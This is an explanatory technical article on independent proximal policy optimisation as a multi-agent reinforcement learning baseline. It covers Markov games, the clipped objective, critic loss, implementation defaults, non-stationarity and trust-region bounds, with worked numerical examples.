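# Independent Proximal Policy Optimisation as a Baseline in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

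## Games with several learning agents

Independent PPO (IPPO) is a method for multi-agent reinforcement learning, the field that studies how several artificial agents learn in the same environment. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In IPPO, each agent runs its own copy of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Because PPO is designed for a single learner, each copy treats the other agents as part of the environment.

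Papers that propose new multi-agent methods often report independent PPO's results next to their own, partly because it is easy to set up. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an experimenter with working single-agent code can run one copy per player. Independent PPO also performs well enough that beating it is meaningful evidence for a new method. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, found that it matched or outperformed more elaborate methods on several difficult battle scenarios from the video game StarCraft II. In those scenarios a whole team shares one reward, and *Reinforcement Learning* accordingly calls independent PPO a strong baseline only for "some cooperative" tasks. Researchers now also use it in games where the agents' interests conflict and in tasks with safety rules, where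 its scores need more careful interpretation.

### Markov games

The usual model for several agents learning in one environment is the Markov game, also known as the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Play runs in steps. At each step the environment is in some state and all agents choose their actions simultaneously. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and on everyone's actions, and each agent receives its own reward. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, writes the whole thing as

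G = (N, S, {Aᵢ}, T, {Rᵢ}, γ, b₀)

where N is the set of agents, S the set of states and Aᵢ the actions open to agent i. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the agents take the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). Rᵢ is agent i's reward function, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and b₀ gives the probabilities of the starting states. With one agent, this is exactly the Markov decision process (MDP), the model behind ordinary reinforcement learning.

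Agents in this basic version see the full state. In most problems they don't, so the model also includes a set of possible observations Oᵢ for each agent and a rule Z that gives the probability of each combination of observations in each state. A single observation can omit something the agent saw earlier and still needs, so an agent may have to act on its history hᵢ, the record of its own past observations and actions.

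In an early experiment, Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put hunters and randomly moving prey on a grid. The state is the position of every hunter and every prey. A hunter can move up, down, left or right, and it observes the relative position of the nearest prey if one is within its limited field of view. Hunters receive a reward for a capture and a penalty for moves without one.

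When all agents receive the same reward, the partially observable Markov game becomes a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralised" means that each agent chooses its actions based only on its own history. The common reward removes any conflict of interest and makes the best joint policy well defined, but finding that policy can still be hard. Garrido-Merchán gives an example small enough to work by hand. A victim is behind the left or the right door with equal probability, and each of two rescuers gets a private signal that is correct 80% of the time. The team scores 10 if both enter the right door, −10 if both enter the wrong one, and a penalty p if they split up.

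If both rescuers follow their signals, they are both right with probability 0.64, both wrong with probability 0.04 and split with probability 0.32, so the expected score is 6.4 − 0.4 + 0.32p, or 6 + 0.32p. With p = −2 this is 5.36, close to the 6 that a planner who saw both signals could achieve. With the same signals but a larger penalty for splitting, p = −20, the expected score is −0.4, and the rescuers do better to ignore their signals and always enter the same door, for an expected score of 0.

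The number of possible joint policies grows quickly with problem size. Two agents, each with two actions and two possible observations per step, have 16,384 deterministic joint policies over three steps and more than a billion over four. Amato (2024) notes in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that solving a finite Dec-POMDP optimally is NEXP-complete, which in practice means that the worst-case running time grows roughly doubly exponentially. Practical methods, including independent PPO, search for a good joint policy without guaranteeing an optimal one.

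### Policies, returns and the policy gradient

A policy πᵢ(a | hᵢ) gives the probability that agent i takes action a after history hᵢ. In modern systems a neural network computes these probabilities, and learning means adjusting the network's parameters θ. The return is the discounted sum of an agent's rewards from some step onward:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

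The value V(s) is the expected return from state s when all agents follow their current policies. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then goes back to its policy. Their difference is the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

which measures how much better an action is than the agent's average behaviour in that state. In a Markov game every agent has its own V, Q and A, and all of them depend on everyone's policy. A hunter's value can fall because its partner has started chasing something else, with no change in the hunter's own behaviour.

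Policy-gradient methods adjust θ directly, so as to raise the expected return. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, give the basic estimate for an independent agent, here without the agent's index:

g = (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇θ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

The second factor, ∇θ log π, is the direction in parameter space that makes the action just taken more probable. The bracket sets the size and sign of the step, and b is a baseline, normally an estimate of the value. If the baseline is 3, an action followed by a return of 5 becomes more likely, and one followed by a return of 1 becomes less likely.

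The gradient of log π is ∇π/π, and the division by π compensates for common actions appearing more often in the data. The baseline b reduces noise in the update without changing its average direction. Action probabilities always sum to one, so ∇θ log π averages to zero over the policy's own actions, and multiplying it by a number that doesn't depend on the action still gives an average of zero. When b is the true value, the term in brackets is a one-sample estimate of the advantage.

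The network that estimates the value is called the critic, and the network that holds the policy is called the actor. PPO uses both and adds a rule called clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability too far in one update. Neither the critic nor clipping changes the agent's objective, which is to maximise its own expected return. Altmann and colleagues point out that modern actor-critic methods in general, however refined, leave each agent's objective misaligned with the group's in a social dilemma, a game in which individual incentives lead to a worse outcome for everyone than mutual cooperation.

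### Equilibrium and welfare in the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest such game. It has one state, one step and two players, each of whom cooperates or defects. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, such that no agent can raise its own return by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could move from 3 to 5 by defecting. The outcome where only one player defects is not an equilibrium either, because the other could move from 0 to 1 by defecting too. That leaves mutual defection as the game's only equilibrium, since a player who switched to cooperation would drop from 1 to 0.

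An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. Mutual defection is the only outcome in the table that is not Pareto optimal, because both players would get 3 instead of 1 by cooperating. The lopsided outcomes are Pareto optimal even though they are unfair, because any change that helps the player with 0 takes something from the player with 5.

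Welfare, the sum of all agents' returns, is 6 at mutual cooperation, 5 when one player defects and 2 at the equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán remarks that a designer who asks only that the agents reach equilibrium has therefore, perhaps unknowingly, chosen a welfare of 2 over 6.

The same dilemma arises whenever T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. Altmann and colleagues use the usual names for two of these inequalities, greed for T > R and fear for P > S. Longer games can have the same structure even though no single move counts as "cooperate" or "defect". In such games, researchers sort whole policies into cooperative and defecting ones, play them against each other and check whether the measured payoffs satisfy the inequalities.

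The dilemma disappears, though, if each player receives the total of both rewards. The four cells then become 6, 5, 5 and 2 for each player, and cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does. Under a common reward, the best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium, since a change that helped one agent would help them all. But not every Nash equilibrium is the best joint policy, because a team can be stuck at a poor one if leaving it requires two agents to change their policies together. A common reward therefore removes the conflict of interest but not the coordination problem. Whether learning agents reach a given equilibrium also depends on the dynamics of training.

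### Independent learning and centralised training

Independent learning splits a problem with n agents into n single-agent problems. Each agent updates its policy from its own observations, actions and rewards. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) points out that this approach scales easily in practice because the agents don't need to communicate or synchronise. Its theoretical weakness is that an agent faces a fixed MDP only while the other agents' policies stay the same, and all the policies change during training.

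At the other extreme, a single controller could see everything and choose every agent's action. The number of joint actions then grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the agents must keep communicating while they act. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions.

Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) is a compromise in which agents train with shared information but act only on their local histories. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), which introduced the benchmark used in the early independent PPO results, traces the idea to the planning literature. Training often happens in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can access the full state and all agents' histories. MAPPO, a close relative of independent PPO, uses CTDE. Its critic receives the full state, or all agents' observations, during training and is not needed afterwards.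 An independent PPO critic receives only its own agent's observations.

The literature does not always use these terms consistently. *Centralized Model and Exploration Policy for Multi-Agent RL* (2021) lists MAPPO as an independent learning algorithm, while Schroeder de Witt and colleagues state that it is not one, because it has a centralised critic. Their own independent PPO isn't fully decentralised in training either, because all agents use one set of network weights and differ only in their inputs, an arrangement known as parameter sharing. Two papers that both report "IPPO" may therefore have run somewhat different algorithms. Amato points out that fully decentralised training is the only option when agents must learn in the field, with no simulator and no central training phase.

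Independent learners have served as a baseline from early on. Tan used them explicitly "as a benchmark" for hunters that shared information. Each hunter ran Q-learning, which keeps a table of action values and after each step nudges the relevant entry towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where α is the learning rate. Hunters that shared their policies or their successful episodes learned faster than independent hunters but ended up no better. Sharing observations could even slow training when the hunters' field of view was too short for the extra information to be of use.

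The independent hunters did clearly worse on tasks where a capture took two hunters. They tended to head straight for the nearest prey, and when they picked different prey they failed. A hunter could not tell whether its partner was close by or far away. Tan then added the partner's relative position to each hunter's observation. These hunters started more slowly, because they had many more situations to learn about, but then overtook the others. Each still learned only from its own experience, so they would also be called independent learners today. The first group had done worse at least in large part because their observations lacked the partner's position.

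In *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, Atif, Haji and colleagues (2026) compared independent and centralised Q-learning in a predator-prey grid world and varied the agents' speed and stamina. Centralised learning had no consistent advantage and often did worse, even when the agents could observe everything. Small grid worlds with exact tables are much simpler than StarCraft, but these results show that a centralised learner is not always stronger.

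Tables are impractical when the observations are images or long lists of unit positions, so later researchers replaced them with neural networks, which gave deep independent Q-learning. They also developed independent actor-critic methods. Both approaches had a reputation for instability by the time Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tried PPO instead.

### Two meanings of a bad outcome

Papers that compare new methods with independent PPO often report that it led to bad outcomes. This can mean either low welfare, where the agents' returns add up to less than they could have, or that the agents violated a stated safety condition, such as a rule that robots must not collide.

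Welfare depends only on the rewards, while a safety condition can concern events that the rewards leave out. Suppose Tan's hunters damaged each other whenever they entered the same cell, but the reward still counted only captures. A pair could catch prey as fast as the grid allows, and so reach the highest possible welfare, while colliding on every hunt. Conversely, mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma gives the lowest welfare but violates no safety condition, because the game has none.

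Welfare gaps and safety violations also have different causes. A gap between equilibrium and best welfare requires at least two agents, since with one agent welfare is that agent's return. But even a single PPO agent will violate a safety limit that its reward omits whenever doing so increases its return. So when independent PPO violates a safety limit, the cause may be neither independent learning nor the presence of several agents.

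Some work deliberately includes cooperation in its definition of safety. *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024) uses independent PPO as one of its baselines for agents with shields, components that block unsafe actions or make them less likely. It defines safe learning as learning that satisfies a set of formal specifications as far as possible, and these can express "social norms or equilibrium conditions" as well as the avoidance of harm. This definition is coherent and lets one tool serve many purposes, but a higher safety score can then reflect fewer accidents, more cooperation or neither.

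One of their example shields shows how much the two measures can differ. In the stag hunt, two players each choose between a stag, which gives a high payoff only if both hunt it, and a hare, which gives a small guaranteed payoff. The shield treats an action as less safe the further the player's past choices have strayed from the game's mixed equilibrium, in which each player randomises so that the other would get the same average payoff from hunting either animal. Two players who randomised independently in those proportions would satisfy the condition perfectly but get only the hare's payoff on average, which is less than if they always hunted the stag together.

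## How independent PPO trains each agent

In independent PPO, the agents play for a while with fixed policies, then each agent improves its policy using its own record of that play, and the cycle repeats. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed the learning rule for a single agent. They wanted to take several gradient steps on each batch of data, but doing so with the ordinary policy gradient often produced "destructively large policy updates".

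One training iteration goes as follows:

1. All agents act with their current policies. At every step each agent stores its observation, its action, the probability its policy gave to that action, and its reward.
2. Each agent's critic assigns a value to every stored observation, and the agent uses these values to compute an advantage for every step.
3. Each agent goes through its batch one or more times. It adjusts its actor to make actions with positive advantages more likely, and its critic to predict returns better.
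4. The agents discard the data and start again with their new policies.

Nothing in this loop refers to the other agents. Every quantity in the formulas below belongs to one agent, and oₜ is whatever input its networks receive at step t.

### Generalised advantage estimation

The advantage calculation starts from the critic's one-step error,

δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)

where rₜ is the reward, γ the discount factor and V the critic's estimate. A positive δₜ means that the step turned out better than the critic predicted. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds the errors of later steps with shrinking weights:

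Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The sum runs to the end of the episode or of the recorded segment. If the segment ends first, the critic's value for the final observation replaces the missing rewards.

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later steps have in the estimate. With λ = 0, the estimate is just δₜ, which has little noise but is affected by any error in the critic. With λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the actual discounted return minus V(oₜ). This estimate is right on average but noisier, because it includes the randomness of every later step.

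Suppose an agent wins after three steps and gets a reward of 1 for the win and nothing before it. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, and some made-up critic values, the calculation gives:

| Step | Reward | V | δ | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.094 | 0.433 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.204 | 0.360 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The critic's value dropped after the second action, so with λ = 0 the update would make that action less likely. With λ = 0.95, the later win outweighs that drop, and the update makes the action more likely. One episode isn't enough to tell whether the agent won because of the action or despite it, so the batch contains many episodes.

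### The clipped objective

PPO compares the policy it is adjusting, π_θ, with the policy that collected the data, π_old. For each recorded action it computes the ratio

ρₜ(θ) = π_θ(aₜ | oₜ) / π_old(aₜ | oₜ)

which equals 1 at the start of every iteration. The actor then climbs the gradient of

L_clip(θ) = average of min( ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ )

over the batch. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range.

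If ε = 0.2 and an action's probability has risen from 0.40 to 0.52, the ratio is 1.3. With an advantage of +2, the unclipped term is 1.3 × 2 = 2.6 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The objective uses the minimum, 2.4, which doesn't depend on θ, so its gradient is zero. The action was good, but the policy has already raised its probability by more than 20%, so this sample adds no gradient to raise it further.

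If the advantage is −2, the two terms are −2.6 and −2.4, and the minimum is −2.6. This is the unclipped term, which still depends on θ. Its gradient is −2.6 ∇θ log π_θ(aₜ | oₜ), so the next step lowers the action's probability. This corrects an earlier increase in the probability of a bad action, perhaps a side effect of other updates. If the objective used only the clipped term, the gradient would be zero here and the increase would not be corrected.

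The same logic applies in reverse when the ratio falls below 0.8:

| | Advantage +2 | Advantage −2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ratio 1.3** | 2.4, no gradient | −2.6, gradient lowers the probability |
| **Ratio 0.7** | 1.4, gradient raises the probability | −1.6, no gradient |

At the first gradient step of an iteration, ρₜ = 1 and the gradient is Aₜ ∇θ log π_θ(aₜ | oₜ), the ordinary policy gradient. Clipping can therefore affect only the later steps an agent takes on the same batch.

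Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated robot tasks with a single learner. They scaled the scores so that 0 was a random policy's score and 1 was the best result. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, against 0.76 for ε = 0.1 and 0.70 for ε = 0.3. Without clipping, the same algorithm averaged −0.39, mostly because it failed badly on one task.

### Clipping does not bound the policy change

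Schulman and colleagues write that clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio outside the clipping range. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) also describes removing an incentive as the aim. Descriptions of PPO often suggest, less carefully, that clipping keeps the new policy close to the old one. Amato, for instance, writes that PPO "limits changes in the policy".

The ratio can leave the range in at least two ways. A single large gradient step can take it from 1.1 to 1.5, and for a good action the gradient is then zero, so it doesn't bring the ratio back. The network's parameters also affect many observations, so steps that raise an action's probability in one situation can raise it in a similar one where the clip has already set the gradient to zero. Even if every ratio stayed within the range, the policy could still change a lot over many iterations, because the range moves with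 it. An action whose probability grew by 20% in each of ten iterations would end up about six times as likely as before.

An earlier algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), strictly limits how far the policy can move in each update. It maximises the unclipped objective while capping the average KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the old and new policies. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes PPO's clipping as an approximation of this constraint that avoids TRPO's computationally demanding second-order calculations. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that PPO gives up TRPO's theoretical guarantees in return for speed. One therefore has to measure how far a policy actually moved. The code in CleanMARL, a small multi-agent library, records both the KL divergence and the fraction of clipped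 ratios, according to its documentation page *Independent Proximal Policy Optimization*.

### The critic's loss

The critic learns to predict a target, V̂ₜ = Aₜ + V_old(oₜ), where V_old is the critic's estimate before the update. In the three-step example, the targets are 0.933, 0.960 and 1. The simplest loss is the squared error (V_φ(oₜ) − V̂ₜ)², where φ denotes the critic's parameters. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) gives this loss and a clipped version as alternatives.

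The clipped version applies the same caution to the critic as to the actor. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, studied both MAPPO and independent PPO, and the clipped loss in their appendix is, for a single sample,

max[ (V_φ(oₜ) − V̂ₜ)², (V_clip − V̂ₜ)² ]

where V_clip is V_φ(oₜ) restricted to the range from V_old(oₜ) − ε to V_old(oₜ) + ε. The formula that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues printed for independent PPO has a minimum in place of this maximum, and the difference is not cosmetic.

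Suppose the old estimate is 3, the target is 5 and ε = 0.2. If the critic's estimate has moved to 3.5, the plain error is 1.5² = 2.25 and the clipped error is 1.8² = 3.24. The maximum is 3.24, which no longer depends on φ, so its gradient is zero and it doesn't move the critic any further in this iteration. The minimum is 2.25, and its gradient still moves the critic towards 5, as it would without clipping.

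Suppose the critic has moved the wrong way, to 2.5. The plain error is 6.25 and the clipped error is 4.84. The maximum selects the plain error, whose gradient brings the critic back. The minimum selects the clipped error, which is constant and has no gradient, so the mistake stays. The minimum therefore restricts the critic only when it should be free to move. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues state that value clipping is meant to restrict the critic's updates. Only the maximum does this, so the printed minimum is probably a misprint. The formula alone does not show which version their code used.

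The clip range for the critic is in units of return, so its effect depends on the size of the rewards. In one task used by Yu and colleagues, where agents must spread out to cover a set of landmarks, episode returns range from below −200 to 0. A critic moving 0.2 per iteration would need about a thousand iterations to cross that range. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by standardising the targets with a running mean and standard deviation, which never hurt training in their tests. Amato's version has a separate clip range for the critic, and he notes that implementations can omit value clipping.

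### The entropy bonus and the full objective

A policy that settles too early on one action stops finding out about the others. PPO can therefore include a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability:

H(oₜ) = −Σₐ π_θ(a | oₜ) log π_θ(a | oₜ)

With five actions, H is log 5 ≈ 1.61 if all are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. The full objective, which the agent maximises, is

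L = L_clip − c_V L_V + c_H H

where L_V is the critic's loss and H the entropy, both averaged over the batch, and c_V and c_H are fixed weights. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues printed plus signs before all three terms. Anyone who implements their formula literally will get a broken algorithm, because maximising it increases the critic's error and minimising it makes the policy worse. The signs above follow Schulman and colleagues.

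### Reusing and discarding the data

The agent discards its batch after a few passes. The ratio ρₜ accounts for changes in the agent's action probabilities at the recorded observations, but those observations still come from the old policies. In a game with several learners, the other agents' policies have also changed since the batch was collected.

Yu and colleagues found that multi-agent PPO tolerates less data reuse than single-agent PPO, which commonly splits each batch into 32 or 64 minibatches and makes tens of passes over it. In their StarCraft experiments with MAPPO, 15 passes gave poor policies on the hard maps, while 5 or 10 worked well. When they split the batch into four minibatches, the agents failed on every selected map. They recommend at most 10 passes on difficult tasks, few or no splits, and a clip range below 0.2.

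The 2020 experiments by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reused data even less. They used γ = 0.99, λ = 0.95, ε = 0.2, and shared actor and critic networks. On most maps, the networks received the agent's last four observations stacked, and the agents made a single pass over each batch. Eight copies of the game ran in parallel for 128 steps each on most maps. On the map where five marines fight six, this gives 8 × 128 × 5 = 5,120 samples if each agent's step counts as one sample. Minibatches of 2,560 then give two gradient steps per iteration. Clipping could affect only the second step, but removing it hurt performance badly.

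### Which variants are still independent

Yu and colleagues define independent PPO as PPO in which both the policy and the value function receive only local inputs. This definition leaves several choices open.

In the strictest variant, each agent has its own actor and critic and trains them only on its own data. With full parameter sharing, the objective averages over all agents' samples. Training is then no longer fully decentralised, but the method still fits the definition of independent PPO because the critic evaluates one agent's observation at a time. The agents also behave identically when given identical inputs. By default, CleanMARL adds each agent's identity to its observation, which lets a shared network distinguish between them.

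Yu and colleagues used MAPPO to measure the effect of sharing networks between agents on ten StarCraft maps. On the easy map 2s3z, the median win rate was 100% with shared networks and 99.1% with separate ones. On the much harder MMM2, it was 90.6% with shared networks and 13.0% with separate ones. Part of this gap may arise because a shared network learns from all agents' samples, while a separate one learns from only one agent's.

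Sharing one network is a disadvantage when agents should behave differently. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of social dilemma games, includes independent PPO with and without sharing. Guo, Shi and colleagues report that sharing speeds up training, while separate networks preserve agent-specific policies and keep the group from converging on uniform conventions. One of their games rewards agents for collecting apples, which grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. Agents with separate networks can divide these jobs permanently, but agents that share a network can do so only if something in their inputs distinguishes them.

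Agents can also share a critic while keeping separate actors. Each agent then has its own behaviour but benefits from value estimates based on all agents' data. Within a single agent, the actor and critic can share some layers. OpenMLRL's *ppo finetuning*, which documents an independent PPO trainer for language-model agents, includes a setting that attaches a value head to the actor. This saves memory, but the critic's errors then affect the actor's layers, and the weight c_V has to balance the actor and critic losses.

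Another choice is whether to give the network memory. A feedforward network uses only its current input, which may be a stack of recent observations. A recurrent network carries a summary of the agent's history from step to step. The method is still independent with a recurrent network because the summary covers only the agent's own history.

Of these choices, only the reward changes what each agent tries to maximise. Schroeder de Witt et al. and Yu et al. gave all agents a common reward. Guo et al. ran independent PPO with either a common reward or individual rewards, and both versions are called IPPO. A claim that "IPPO cooperates" or "IPPO defects" therefore means little unless the reader knows which reward the agents received.

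### The difference from MAPPO

MAPPO differs from independent PPO in the critic's input. The actor, the probability ratio, the clipping and the entropy bonus are the same. In the one-step error, the state s replaces the agent's own observation o:

- Independent PPO: δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)
- MAPPO: δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

*BenchMARL* (2023), which introduced a library for comparing multi-agent algorithms, classifies the two identically in every respect except whether the critic has full observability.

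Suppose a soldier cannot see whether allies are close behind it. Its expected return is 8 with allies nearby and 2 without them, and both situations are equally common. A critic that sees only the soldier's observation learns the average, 5. If the soldier takes an ordinary action with allies nearby and gets 8, the local advantage is +3, and the action becomes more likely even though it was no better than usual. Without allies, the same action returns 2 and its advantage is −3. These errors cancel over many samples because the soldier behaves the same way in both situations, but they add noise to every update. A critic that sees the allies gives an advantage of 0 in both cases.

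MAPPO's critic can thus make learning less noisy, but like any critic it doesn't change the agent's objective. Guo and colleagues write that its centralised value function helps to "incentivize agents to perform prosocial behaviors". That claim is hard to justify if each agent still receives its own reward, because any such incentive has to come from the reward.

"The whole state" can also mean several things. Yu and colleagues tried concatenating all agents' observations, but this input grows with the number of agents and did poorly on maps with many agents. The state that the StarCraft benchmark supplies is more compact but omits details found in the local observations, such as which actions an agent can currently take. Their best results came from combining this state with the agent's own observation, in some cases after removing duplicate features. In the card game Hanabi, where players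 see everyone's cards except their own, MAPPO's critic also receives the agent's own cards. In their football scenarios, every agent already observes everything, so MAPPO and independent PPO are the same algorithm.

### Implementations and their defaults

Several libraries now include independent PPO. *JaxMARL* (2023) introduced an implementation that runs both the games and the learning on GPUs, and Guo and colleagues used it to build their own suite. Mava, a similar library, provides feedforward and recurrent versions of multi-agent PPO as separate programs.

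Implementations called independent PPO can differ in many of the choices above, as BenchMARL's source code shows. Its critic receives only local observations, but separate settings control whether agents share an actor and whether they share a critic. The code uses individual rewards if the game provides them and otherwise copies the single reward to every agent. It also turns advantage normalisation off, whereas Schroeder de Witt and colleagues always rescaled the advantages to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It passes no value-clipping setting to its loss function and takes values such as ε and λ from a separate configuration.

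CleanMARL computes its advantages by a different route, subtracting the critic's value from a λ-weighted return, which is algebraically the same as GAE. Its default settings, those of the robotics library skrl in skrl's *Independent Proximal Policy Optimization (IPPO)*, and the 2020 experiments all use γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, but they differ elsewhere:

| Setting | Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | CleanMARL | skrl |
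|---|---|---|---|
| Passes over each batch | 1 on most maps, otherwise 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Value clipping | on | none | off |
| Entropy weight c_H | 0.005 on most maps, otherwise 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 on most maps, otherwise 0.0005 | 0.0008 | 0.001 |
| Limit on gradient size | 0.5 | none | 0.5 |

Yu and colleagues' results suggest that the number of passes alone can decide whether agents learn a hard task, so "IPPO with default settings" is not a single baseline. Defaults can also distort comparisons within one library. In CleanMARL's *Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization*, the critic has 64 hidden units per layer, while the library's independent PPO critic has 32. With these defaults, MAPPO has a larger critic as well as more information, so researchers can't attribute a difference in scores to the information alone.

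## What changes when every agent learns at once

All agents in independent PPO update at the same time, so the behaviour that produced an agent's data has already changed when the next round of play starts. Researchers use the term non-stationarity to describe how each agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning.

For an agent i that sees the full state, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ depends partly on what the others do:

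Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

The sum runs over the other agents' joint actions a₋ᵢ, and π₋ᵢ is their joint policy. The rules of the game, T, never change, but Pᵢ and the agent's expected reward for each action change whenever another agent updates its policy.

Consider a game with a common reward in which two agents simultaneously choose, once, whether to act or hold back. The team gets 2 if exactly one agent acts, −1 if both act and 0 if neither does. If the partner acts with probability q, an agent expects 2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q from acting and 2q from holding back. Acting is therefore better by 2 − 5q. At q = 0.1 it is better by 1.5, and at q = 0.6 it is worse by 1. An agent can correctly conclude from its data that acting is better and be wrong one update later, because its partner's update has changed q.

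An agent also can't tell its partner's exploration from chance. PPO agents explore by sampling actions from their policies, and independent learners generally don't see each other's choices. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) analyses a model in which each player observes the state, its own actions and the rewards, but never the other player's actions. Suppose the partner in the small game acts 10% of the time. When the agent acts, it then gets mostly 2s and an occasional −1, just as it would from a slot machine with fixed odds that pays 2 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise. But the partner, unlike the machine, may soon stop acting or start acting all the time.

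### Where the single-agent proof fails

The theory behind TRPO, PPO's predecessor, guarantees that a small enough update in a good direction improves a single agent's return. It rests on a lower bound for the return J of a new policy π̃:

J(π̃) ≥ L(π̃) − 4γξα² / (1 − γ)²

L(π̃) estimates the new policy's return using the states that the old policy visited, and ξ is the size of the largest advantage. The policy change α is the total variation distance between the two policies in the state where they differ most, which is the amount of probability that has to move between actions to turn the old policy into the new one. For small steps, the estimated gain is proportional to α and the penalty to α², so the gain exceeds the penalty once the step is small enough.

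*Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2022) shows where this argument fails with several learners. The argument assumes that the agent reaches different states only because its own policy changed. When the other agents learn too, their updates also change which states it reaches. The agent's advantages don't account for this because they were computed against the others' old policies.

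The agents' policy changes also compound. The probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' individual probabilities, so the joint ratio between new and old policies is the product of the individual ratios. If five agents' ratios each lie between 0.8 and 1.2, the joint ratio lies between 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 and 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49.

| Agents | Joint ratio if each is within 0.8–1.2 | Joint ratio if each is within 0.95–1.05 |
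|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80–1.20 | 0.95–1.05 |
| 2 | 0.64–1.44 | 0.90–1.10 |
| 5 | 0.33–2.49 | 0.77–1.28 |
| 10 | 0.11–6.19 | 0.60–1.63 |
| 27 | 0.002–137 | 0.25–3.73 |

These extremes occur only for joint actions where every agent's ratio is at the same end of its range, but they show that a clip range that is conservative for one agent can allow a large change in what the team does. To keep the joint ratio of five agents below 1.2, each individual ratio would have to stay below about 1.04.

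### Trust-region bounds for decentralised PPO

One remedy is to clip the joint ratio instead. This treats the team as a single learner, so the single-agent bound applies to its joint policy. But the agents would need each other's ratios and an advantage for every joint action, so they would no longer be independent. Sun and colleagues asked whether clipping individual ratios, as both independent PPO and MAPPO do, can also have a guarantee.

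Their theorem assumes that all agents share one reward, that their local states together make up the full state, and that no advantage exceeds ξ in size. For N agents, the change in expected return, as measured from agent k's local states, satisfies

J(π̃ₖ) − J(πₖ) ≥ [ Σⱼ Uₖ(π̃ⱼ) − 2Nγξα / (1 − γ) ] / (1 − γ)

The estimated gain from agent j's update, Uₖ(π̃ⱼ), contains only agent j's own ratio. α is the sum of all agents' policy changes, each averaged over states. Sun and colleagues conclude that using individual ratios is safe if the total change across all agents stays small.

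The clip range should shrink as the number of agents grows. The total policy change across N agents stays within a limit δ if each agent's policy changes by at most δ/N, and an agent's policy provably changes by at most ε if its ratios stay between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε. A total limit of 0.5 would thus allow ε = 0.1 for five agents but only about 0.019 for 27.

However, the printed bound is too weak to prove improvement in practice. Its penalty is proportional to α, not α². The estimated gains can add up to at most 2ξα, which exceeds the penalty only if γ < 1/(N + 1). For two agents, that means a discount factor below 1/3, while experiments typically use 0.99. Smaller steps don't help, because the gain and the penalty shrink at the same rate. The weakness comes from one step in the proof, which substitutes the constant ξ for a quantity that shrinks with the policy change. Keeping that quantity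 would make the penalty quadratic again, so small updates are probably still justified.

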